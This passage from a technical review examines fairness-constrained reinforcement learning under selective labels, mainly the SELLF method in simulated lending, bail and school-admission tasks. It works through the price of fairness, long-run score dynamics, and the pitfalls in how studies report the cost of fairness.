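Pessimism about rejected members of group 2 has hidden a gap of 30 points. In general, the calculated rate for group $g$ is the true rate times

$$\kappa_g=1-\frac{r_g\,\epsilon_g}{\tilde\phi_g},$$

where $r_g$ is the share of the group that the bank rejects, $\epsilon_g$ is the predictor's average error on those people, and $\tilde\phi_g$ is the share of the whole group that the program counts as good borrowers. If the bank rejects 75 members of group 2, the error is $(5-20)/75=-0.2$, so $\kappa_2=1+0.75\times0.2/0.25=1.6$. This matches the rise from 50% to 80%.

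The bank can't observe $\epsilon_g$ directly, so SELLF estimates it by inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. If applicants with a score of 3 make up 30% of the rejected but only 5% of the accepted, each accepted applicant with that score counts six times. An applicant counts as accepted if at least one of the policies used during training accepts them. This keeps the weights from becoming extreme, because an applicant with a 10% chance under each of ten policies has a 65% chance of acceptance by at least one. SELLF uses the same kind of weighting to train the predictor.

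Very large weights would still make the estimate depend on a handful of people, so a regularizer penalizes the average squared weight. Suppose low scorers are 10% of the accepted and 90% of the rejected. Their weight is 9, the high scorers' weight is about 0.11, and the average squared weight is 8.1. If the low scorers' shares were 30% and 70%, the average would be 1.8. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty by accepting more people of the kinds it usually rejects. The paper's main text adds this penalty to an objective to be maximized, which would encourage large weights, but its pseudocode correctly subtracts it.

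The last part is A-PPO's threshold term, but it uses the calculated disparity instead of the true one and half the tolerance. It can favor the fairer action because the calculated disparity includes the current decision. In lending, raising the term's weight from 1 to 10 lowered the calculated disparity from 0.30 to 0.02.

The regularizer also needs careful tuning. In a lending test that compared decision accuracy between groups, weights for the disadvantaged group rose above 150 without the regularizer. Of the five regularizer coefficients tested, 0.1 gave the lowest true disparity and 0.2 gave the highest, because at 0.2 the policy accepted too many people who would default.

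### What the guarantee requires

SELLF's theory assumes overlap, meaning that anyone the current policy might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. If the bank has never lent to people with a score of 1, no weighting of the data can show how they would have behaved.

Given overlap, the true disparity provably stays within $\omega$ if the calculated disparity and the prediction errors are both small enough. These conditions are very strict for equal opportunity. With a tolerance of 0.05 and errors in only one group, the predictor's count of good borrowers can be off by at most about 2.4%. In the example above, it was off by 15 out of 25, or 60%.

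The theorem can't certify the results of the lending experiment. Even if each group supplied 250,000 accepted applicants, the most that 500,000 training steps allow, the formula would add at least 0.14 to the estimated error at 95% confidence. But a bank that rejects 30% of a group and counts 60% of the group as good borrowers would need an error below 0.05. The program also doesn't check the theorem's conditions during training. The evidence for SELLF therefore comes from its experiments.

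### The lending results

The lending simulation takes its starting scores and repayment rates from American credit data. Scores run from 1 to 10, and a borrower's score rises by one after repayment and falls by one after default. A repaid loan earns 0.2 units and a default loses 0.8, so a loan breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%.

The researchers trained each method for 500,000 steps with a tolerance of 0.05, then ran the trained policy ten times for 10,000 decisions. PPO, A-PPO, FOCOPS and ELBERT-PO had no access to rejected applicants' outcomes. For comparison, one version of A-PPO received every applicant's true outcome. A "semi-stochastic" version of SELLF deliberately violated the overlap assumption by rejecting anyone whose approval probability was below 25%.

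| Method | Disparity | Reported reward | Profit | Profit lost compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 625 | – |
| A-PPO | 0.37 | 1,627 | 627 | none |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 627 | none |
| ELBERT-PO | 0.30 | 1,630 | 630 | none |
| A-PPO with true outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 157 | 75% |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 246 | 61% |
| SELLF, semi-stochastic | 0.05 | 1,326 | 326 | 48% |

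The three fairness methods without access to true outcomes behaved much like ordinary PPO, as expected from the zero gap. Both versions of SELLF stayed within the tolerance, even though they had no outcomes for rejected applicants.

The paper does not report profit, so the profit column is the reported reward minus the 1,000 units every agent starts with. The clearest evidence that the reward includes those units is a bail simulation in which FOCOPS released nobody, so it could not gain or lose anything, and its reported reward was exactly 1,000.

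Excluding the bank's starting money makes the cost of fairness look much larger. The bank would have kept that money even if it had rejected everyone, so it should be left out of the comparison. A-PPO with true outcomes earned 468 units less than PPO, which is 29% of PPO's reported 1,625 units but 75% of the 625 it earned. SELLF earned 378 units less than PPO, which is 23% of the reported figure and 61% of the profit. If the agents had started with 10,000 units, the same loss of 468 would have been about 4% of the reported figure.

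A fair lender can also do better than A-PPO with true outcomes. Semi-stochastic SELLF made twice the profit with the same disparity after rounding, and a lender with full information could copy its policy. Equal opportunity at this tolerance therefore cost at most 48% of PPO's profit in this simulation, and a better method might lower that figure. The researchers attribute SELLF's higher reward to its accepting risky applicants more readily.

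The researchers trained each method only once, so the ten runs all used the same trained policy. The reported standard deviations of 12 to 17 units therefore reflect chance variation in deployment but not in training. ELBERT-PO's lower disparity of 0.30 may be due to chance in training, since a penalty on a gap of zero could not have caused it.

### Bail decisions and school admissions

Two other simulations used different fairness measures. In the bail task, the share of correct decisions should be equal for African American and Caucasian defendants. In the school task, which selects students for a preparatory program, the groups should have equal shares of students who would pass the exam. The table shows the gain or loss from the starting 1,000 units.

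| Method | Bail: disparity | Bail: gain or loss | School: disparity | School: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.09 | −1 | 0.15 | 220 |
| A-PPO | 0.06 | −161 | 0.14 | 203 |
| FOCOPS | 0.13 | 0 | 0.18 | 162 |
| ELBERT-PO | 0.12 | −242 | 0.18 | 211 |
| A-PPO with true outcomes | 0.08 | −80 | 0.12 | 69 |
| SELLF | 0.05 | −9 | 0.12 | 132 |
| SELLF, semi-stochastic | 0.02 | −44 | 0.14 | 158 |

Only the two versions of SELLF met the tolerance in the bail task. No method earned a positive return there, because the penalty for releasing someone who reoffends is nine times the reward for a successful release. In the school task, every method missed the tolerance, including the one given true outcomes. Admission decisions have limited influence on who would pass, which depends heavily on students' initial circumstances. SELLF lowered the disparity by 3 points, but its gain was 40% smaller than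 PPO's.

The researchers also tested equal opportunity in these two settings. In the bail task, FOCOPS and semi-stochastic SELLF reached zero disparity by releasing almost nobody. Requiring a minimum true positive rate would rule out this degenerate solution. In the school task, PPO had a disparity of 0.27. SELLF lowered it to 0.04 but gave up 24% of the gain, while FOCOPS lowered it to 0.05 without giving up any.

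That last result is puzzling, because a method should not be able to correct a gap that it measures as zero. The paper's main text says all the baselines used outcomes from accepted people only, but its appendix says FOCOPS received the disparity calculated with predicted outcomes. If the appendix is right, an ordinary constrained method with a label predictor can sometimes match SELLF, though it failed badly in lending. The paper doesn't test Lagrangian PPO with a label predictor, which would be the most useful comparison.

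SELLF needs more computation than PPO, but not much in absolute terms. The following table gives the training times in minutes.

| Method | Lending | Bail | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.3 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
| A-PPO | 7.8 | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| FOCOPS | 10.7 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| ELBERT-PO | 13.7 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| SELLF | 15.8 | 16.8 | 22.4 |

### Learning from real applicants

The rewards above don't include losses during training. Each method made 500,000 training decisions before the 10,000 that were measured. If a bank trained on its own customers, those would all be real loan decisions. In the lending simulation, approving someone with a 50% chance of repaying loses 0.3 units on average, more than a repaid loan earns. Borrowers who default also lose a point on their credit score, so some of the people who supply the missing information end up worse off. The researchers propose a version that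 learns from historical records as future work, since training on live decisions may not be feasible where the stakes are high.

A bank can limit these losses by exploring less widely. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, let the bank approve some applicants below its cutoff, but only down to a second, lower bound that moves as the estimates improve. They also consider offering small loans first. The bank loses less if the borrower defaults on a small loan, but it also learns less, since someone may repay a small loan and default on a large one. Applicants below the lower bound still have no chance of acceptance, so SELLF's overlap assumption would fail for them.

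SELLF also assumes that the chance of repayment at a given score stays constant, and that acceptance depends only on recorded information. The second assumption often fails in practice. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of staff who reject an applicant because of a court judgment that the scoring model doesn't include. Accepted applicants are then more likely to repay than rejected applicants with the same recorded features, and weighting can't correct the difference.

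Kozodoi and colleagues had unusual data, a set of real micro-loans that a lender had approved at random. On these data, inferring outcomes for rejected applicants improved credit scoring only modestly. Correcting the evaluation of scoring models was more promising and raised profit by about 8% when the lender used the corrected evaluation to choose its acceptance rate. They did not study fairness, but approving a small random sample of applicants would also let a bank directly check its true positive rates.

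Many lenders use fixed cutoffs and won't approve anyone at random. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo wrote in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (October 2026) that SELLF cannot handle such decisions. Their alternative replaces the guess about each rejected applicant with a range. If the chance of repayment changes by at most 15 percentage points per point of score, and people with a score of 6 repay 60% of the time, those with a score of 5 repay between 45% and 75% of the time. The bank trains against the worst case within the range. In a lending simulation, this came close to the performance of a method with access to every outcome. However, the fairness measure was demographic parity, which doesn't need the missing outcomes. A bank with a fixed cutoff also cannot learn the 15-point limit from accepted applicants alone.

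For equal opportunity, such ranges can be too wide to be useful. Suppose a bank has accepted 40 good borrowers from a group and rejected 60 people whose chance of repaying is between 20% and 40%. Between 12 and 24 of them would have repaid, so the group's true positive rate is between 62.5% and 77%. A bank with a tolerance of 5 points could not tell whether it complies. A range can still rule out bad policies. For some ways of measuring losses, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, can prove that an existing decision rule is inefficient and construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

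## Why the reported cost in return varies

The reported loss from fairness constraints ranges from 0.3% of a bank's reward, in Wen and colleagues' loan simulation, to about half of a bank's profit when it sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. In some experiments, the fair policy earned more than the unconstrained one. Much of this variation depends on what researchers compare the fair policy with and how their simulated borrowers respond to loans.

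### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the best possible return that a decision-maker gives up to meet a fairness constraint. Let $\Pi$ be the set of available policies and $\Pi_\omega$ the policies in it whose disparity is at most $\omega$. Then

$$\text{PoF}(\omega)=1-\frac{J^\star_\omega}{J^\star},\qquad J^\star=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi),\quad J^\star_\omega=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_\omega}J(\pi).$$

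If the best policy earns 100 and the best fair policy earns 80, the price is 20%.

The cost in return cannot be negative, because every policy in $\Pi_\omega$ also belongs to $\Pi$. An unconstrained bank can therefore copy the best fair policy, so $J^\star_\omega\le J^\star$. A stricter tolerance only removes policies from $\Pi_\omega$, so it cannot lower the cost. The proof requires that, before the constraint applies, both banks have the same policies and information, face the same population and measure return in the same way. Expressing the cost as a ratio also requires a positive $J^\star$.

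Experiments compare two trained policies, and each may fall short of the best it could be. If the unconstrained program reaches a return of $J_u$ and the fair one $J_f$, the reported cost is

$$J_u-J_f=(J^\star-J^\star_\omega)+(J^\star_\omega-J_f)-(J^\star-J_u).$$

The reported cost in return is the true cost plus the constrained policy's shortfall minus the baseline's shortfall, where a shortfall is the gap between the best possible return and the return training reaches. Suppose the best possible returns are 100 without the constraint and 97 with it, but training reaches only 90 without it and 94 with it. The true cost is 3, but the reported cost is −4 because the baseline falls short by 10 and the constrained policy by only 3.

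### How a fair policy can appear to earn more

The simplest explanation for the variation is a poorly trained baseline. In Yu and colleagues' lending experiment, agents trained for fairness earned more than unconstrained PPO, which had failed to find a more profitable policy.

A fairness penalty can also help the program explore. Suppose each loan earns 0.2 if repaid and loses 0.8 if not, so the bank breaks even when 80% are repaid, and one kind of applicant repays 85% of the time. If the policy approves only 1% of these applicants, it makes about ten loans per 1,000 of them. There is an 18% chance that at least three of the ten default, which would make this profitable kind of applicant look unprofitable. A penalty that pushes the bank to approve more of them gives the program more data. To test whether this explains a gain in return, researchers could give the unconstrained program its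 own exploration bonus, or switch off the penalty halfway through training and see whether the extra profit remains.

A short-sighted baseline can also make a fairness constraint appear to raise return. Suppose an applicant repays half the time, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1.2. The loan loses 0.1 on average, so a bank that considers only the current round rejects the applicant. But suppose repayment raises the applicant's chance of repaying a second loan to 90%, and the bank makes no second loan after a default. The second round is then worth $0.5\times(0.9-0.12)=0.39$, and both rounds together earn 0.29 on average. A constraint that forces the first loan therefore adds 0.29 to the short-sighted bank's return, but a far-sighted bank would make the loan without the constraint.

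The evaluation score sometimes includes fairness, as it did in two of the three simulations by Yu and colleagues. For example, a score might be the return minus 50 times the disparity. A policy with a return of 100 and a disparity of 0.20 would then score 90, while one with a return of 95 and a disparity of 0.02 would score 94, so the fairer policy would score higher despite its lower return.

Finally, the reported cost can vary because decision-makers have different or faulty information. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* proves that a bank that systematically underestimates a group's scores lends to too few members of that group. Suppose a bank believes that some applicants in group 2 repay 75% of the time, but the true figure is 85%. With the same loan terms as above, it wrongly rejects them. A fairness constraint that makes it accept 100 of them earns it $100\times(0.85\times0.2-0.15\times0.8)=5$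 units. With correct estimates, the bank would have earned the same amount without any constraint.

### One round and many rounds

Jabbari and Wang prove bounds on the price of fairness in a simplified lending model where, as in the lending simulation, repayment raises scores and default lowers them. A policy is fair if the groups' average scores differ by at most $\alpha$ after the decisions take effect. They define this price as the worst case over all possible populations, so it measures the largest possible loss rather than the usual loss.

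In a single round it can be almost total. The following example adapts their construction. Scores run from 0 to 1, everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.51 and always repays, and everyone in group 2 has a score of 0.50 and repays half the time. A loan earns or loses 1 and moves the borrower's score by 0.1. Loans to group 2 therefore make no profit on average and leave its average score unchanged. The unconstrained bank lends to all of group 1, whose average rises to 0.61, and the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.11. With $\alpha=0.02$, group 1's average may rise by only 0.01, so the bank can lend to just 10% of its members and loses 90% of its profit. (The published version of the example overlooks that loans to group 2 would narrow the gap slightly. The numbers here avoid the problem.)

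In this example, the fair bank meets the constraint by turning away people in group 1 who would certainly repay, which helps nobody in group 2. Most of the lost return comes from defining fairness so that one group's progress counts as a harm.

Jabbari and Wang also show that the price can be high when the groups' score distributions are nearly identical, provided the bank refuses borrowers who would lose it money and probably end up with lower scores. This result holds only if the tolerance $\alpha$ is very strict. The unconstrained bank uses the same cutoff for both groups, so if their distributions differ by 1% (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of scores), the gap in average scores afterwards is at most 0.01, and the price is zero for any $\alpha$ of 0.01 or more. The paper's upper bound on the price in favorable single-round cases is also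 weak, because the share of profit it guarantees the bank will keep is always below an eighth.

The share of return lost to the fairness constraint can shrink to almost nothing over many rounds. Under an "investment" policy, the bank keeps lending to people who have repaid every loan so far, including some who are unprofitable at first but likely to improve. Nearly all of them eventually reach the highest score, in both groups. The early losses are fixed, so they become a smaller share of the total as later profits add up. If the bank gives up 20 units at the start and could otherwise earn 1 unit per round, it loses 20% of its return over 100 rounds and 2% over 1,000.

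The theorem needs strong assumptions. Borrowers must rarely default, each repayment must cut the chance of default by at least two-thirds, and people with the highest score must never default. The tolerance must also be wide enough to cover the gap left by people the bank never lends to, plus a margin. In a second version, the bank makes several loans to each person before updating the score, and the conditions on default are replaced by a requirement that every possible borrower's score rise on average. The paper calls this condition much milder, but it excludes anyone whose score loans would lower on average. In both versions, the most profitable long-run policy makes largely the same loans as the fair one, which is why fairness reduces return so little.

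A longer horizon can also increase the percentage of return lost to the fairness constraint, although the paper has no theorem about this. Suppose the unconstrained bank earns 100 per round, and the cheapest way to equalize acceptance rates is to lend to people who often default. Their scores fall, so the bank's loss grows from 5 in the first round to 10, 15 and 20 in the next three. The bank loses 5% of its return over one round and 12.5% over four.

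The paper's long-run experiment simulated a million people for 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximized immediate profit. That baseline is short-sighted, so beating it does not mean that fairness raised the highest achievable profit. The settings may also have made the baseline especially weak. The appendix lists a score gain of 2 for repayment and a loss of 14 for default, with equal profits and losses for the bank. Lending to anyone with a repayment chance between 50% and 87.5% would then be profitable on average but would lower the borrower's expected score, so repeated lending would gradually make these customers less creditworthy. According to the main text, all settings rule this out, so the 14 may be a misprint.

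### A frontier without feedback

Eaton and colleagues tested FairFictRL, the game between a learner and a regulator, on a small network where decisions don't improve anyone's future. As they raised the minimum average reward that each of the three groups had to receive, total reward fell steadily and the groups' rewards converged until they were equal.

The published frontier is a graph, but extending the earlier calculation for a minimum of 0.04 gives its approximate shape. With nodes that pay 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step, a minimum of $m$ for each group takes up a share $15m$ of the agent's time at the two lower-paying groups' nodes, so the average reward is at most

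$$m+m+0.3(1-15m)=0.3-2.5m.$$

| Minimum for each group | Highest average reward | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.250 | 17% |
| 0.04 | 0.200 | 33% |
| 0.0545 | 0.164 | 45% |

No policy can guarantee every group more than about 0.0545, and at that level all three groups receive the same amount. This calculation ignores travel time between nodes, so the true frontier may be somewhat lower.

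The experiment used value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy for a problem this small, so poor training is unlikely to explain the falling reward. The agent loses reward because it has to spend time at nodes that give less, and these nodes give no more on later visits. In lending, by contrast, borrowers who repay can become better customers, so the same kind of constraint may reduce return less.

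### Why long-run results disagree

Whether generous lending helps a group depends on who receives the extra loans. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* describes this with an outcome curve, which plots the change in a group's average score against the share of the group the bank accepts. The curve first rises, as the bank accepts people who will probably repay, then falls and may drop below zero.

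In the following example, repayment adds 1 point to a borrower's score and default subtracts 2. The bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. Of the 100 people in the disadvantaged group, 30 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 40 have a 40% chance.

| Accepted | True positive rate | Change in average score | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 30 | 42% | +0.21 | 15 |
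| Best 60 | 75% | +0.24 | 0 |
| All 100 | 100% | −0.08 | −80 |

A profit-maximizing bank accepts the best 30 applicants from a group. If equal opportunity requires a true positive rate of 75%, the group gains more than under profit maximization. If it requires 100%, the group ends up worse off than if the bank had rejected everyone. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* proves that equal opportunity can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Decline is a particular risk when the disadvantaged group is small, because it is then cheaper for the bank to lend too much to that group than to turn away good borrowers from the larger one. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if that group already has the higher true positive rate.

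Profit maximization never lowers the group's average score in this model because the bank is assumed to lend only to people whose scores would rise on average. In the example, the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, while a borrower's score rises on average at anything above 67%. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary loan, since a bank can lose the whole amount and earns only interest. It would fail for a lender that profits from fees even when customers default.

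Two later studies used the same American credit-score data and seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) seeks a single fixed policy that leads the population to a stable state in which equal opportunity holds. It models each group's scores as a Markov chain, a process in which the next score depends only on the current situation, and imposes conditions that make the chain settle in the same state from any starting point. In simulations of 200 steps, the policy reached the same low level of unfairness as a rule that enforced equal opportunity at every step. It earned only slightly less profit than an unfair rule that maximized short-term profit. The step-by-step fair rule achieved equality by lending to everyone.

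*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that simulates a system under many settings and finds which ones matter most for long-term fairness. Its lending study covered 768 combinations of decision rule, bank preferences and credit-score changes. The choice between maximizing profit and equalizing opportunity explained about 77% of the variation in long-term fairness, and profit maximization did better on that measure.

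| | Rateike and colleagues | She and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a default | Score stays the same | Score falls, typically by 16 to 40 points |
| Equal-opportunity rule | Planned for the long run, with known dynamics | Cutoffs set for the current population |
| Fairness measure | Gap in true positive rates | Largest increase in the gap in acceptance rates |

The effect of a default on their credit scores matters most for borrowers. If a default leaves the score unchanged, a loan can only help. If repayment adds 12 points and default subtracts 32, a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is below 73%. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* predicts that an equal-opportunity rule that accepts many such people will widen the gap in scores between groups.

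The measure in *FairSense* also favors rules that are unfair from the start. Suppose the gap in acceptance rates goes from 30 to 31 percentage points under profit maximization and from 10 to 16 under equal opportunity. Profit maximization looks better because its gap grew by 1 point instead of 6, although its final gap is almost twice as large. The measure shows whether a system gets worse after launch, which is the tool's purpose, but not which rule treats the groups more equally. It also scores an equal-opportunity rule by acceptance rates, which that rule isn't designed to equalize. *FairSense* did not check its simulations against real lending, and says that doing so would be very difficult and ethically questionable.

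The result of Rateike and colleagues is limited because their policy relied on known repayment rates and score dynamics, while the short-term rules were simple models retrained at each step. The small loss of profit is relative to a short-sighted rule, so the full loss due to fairness could be larger. The result also depends on the time horizon, since another policy, designed to raise everyone's ability to repay, was fairer than theirs for about 40 steps and then became highly unfair.

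The two studies are therefore compatible. One shows that a bank can plan for equal opportunity with little loss of return when it knows how borrowers respond and its loans do them no harm, while the other shows that enforcing equal opportunity on the current population can backfire when defaults are damaging. Running both rules under both sets of dynamics, with the same measure, would show how much each difference contributes to the gap in results.

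A theoretical result in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) explains when more fairness should recover its cost to a bank. The bank chooses its cutoffs on existing data, then applies them again after its decisions have changed people's scores. Accepting an applicant exactly at the break-even point has no expected cost in the first round. If break-even is an 80% chance of repayment, and repaying raises the applicant's chance to 85%, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.05 under the loan terms used earlier (a gain of 0.2 or a loss of 0.8). The applicant repays the first loan 80% of the time, so accepting rather than rejecting them adds $0.8\times0.05=0.04$ in the next round. Lowering the cutoff slightly therefore raises later profit, and a small weight on fairness lowers the cutoff for the disadvantaged group.

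The conclusion is simplest if fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, because this never requires the bank to reject more people. If fairness means closing the gap between groups, the bank may also reject more of the advantaged group, and the conclusion then holds only if the gain from one group outweighs the loss from the other. In both cases, the comparison is with policies chosen on the old data. A far-sighted bank would lower its cutoff for profit alone, so a fairness constraint still can't raise profit above what that bank would earn without it.

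A decision-maker can gain without borrowers being better off. If its loss counts classification errors, including the rejection of people who would have repaid, it can gain when a borrower defaults, because that person is then easier to reject. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, with such a loss, a fairer policy can look better for both sides while the qualifications of the people it accepts decline.

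### What a sound comparison needs

All methods in a comparison should use the same fairness measure and tolerance, and the measure should be separate from the return. The baseline should have the same planning horizon and information as the fair method.

The reported loss in return can depend heavily on the tolerance chosen. In the one-round example above, the loss was zero at a tolerance of 0.11 and 100% at 0.01. Researchers should report a frontier showing the return at several tolerances, much as Spoor and colleagues did for robots.

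Unequal tuning effort can substantially change the reported cost. Suppose 20 settings of a method are equally good, and chance gives their measured returns a standard deviation of 50. The best of the 20 will typically score about 93 above the average by chance alone. If researchers try 20 settings for their own method but only one for the baseline, and report the best result without rerunning that setting, their method gets this advantage and the baseline does not.

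The reported cost in return varies partly because return depends on the random seed used in training. With five seeds per method and a standard deviation of 50 across seeds, the difference between two methods' average returns has a standard error of about 32, so a measured cost of 20 could easily be due to chance. Evaluating one trained policy many times does not replace training with several seeds, because it leaves out the variation between training runs.

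If a program learns by making decisions about real people, unfair decisions affect them as much during training as afterward. A study should therefore count violations and lost return both during and after training.

A percentage loss also needs a stated zero point. For lending, a natural choice is the return from rejecting everyone, which leaves the bank's starting cash out of the calculation. A second reference point, such as a policy that ignores all information about applicants, can also be useful. In the simulation of Wen and colleagues, demographic parity lowered the bank's reward from 10.43 to 10.40, or 0.3%. But a policy that ignored applicant information already earned 10.00, so the constraint removed 7% of the reward gained by using that information. If even the best policy loses money, as in some bail simulations, a percentage is meaningless and only the absolute difference should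 appear.

None of the main studies meets all of these conditions.

| Study | Strength of the comparison | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Hand-designed rules as additional baselines | Return includes fairness in two of three tasks |
| Xu and colleagues | Several penalty weights for ELBERT-PO | Much weaker weights for A-PPO than its inventors used |
| *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* | Same tolerance for every method | One training run per method; starting cash in the return |
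| Satija and colleagues | Violations counted during learning | Different code refinements for PPO and the fair methods |
| Spoor and colleagues | Frontiers, two limits per task and ten seeds | One PID setting; no fairness measure |
| Eaton and colleagues | Frontier over several minimum rewards | One small network with three separate groups |
| Jabbari and Wang | Single-round price at many tolerances | No far-sighted unconstrained baseline in the long-run test |
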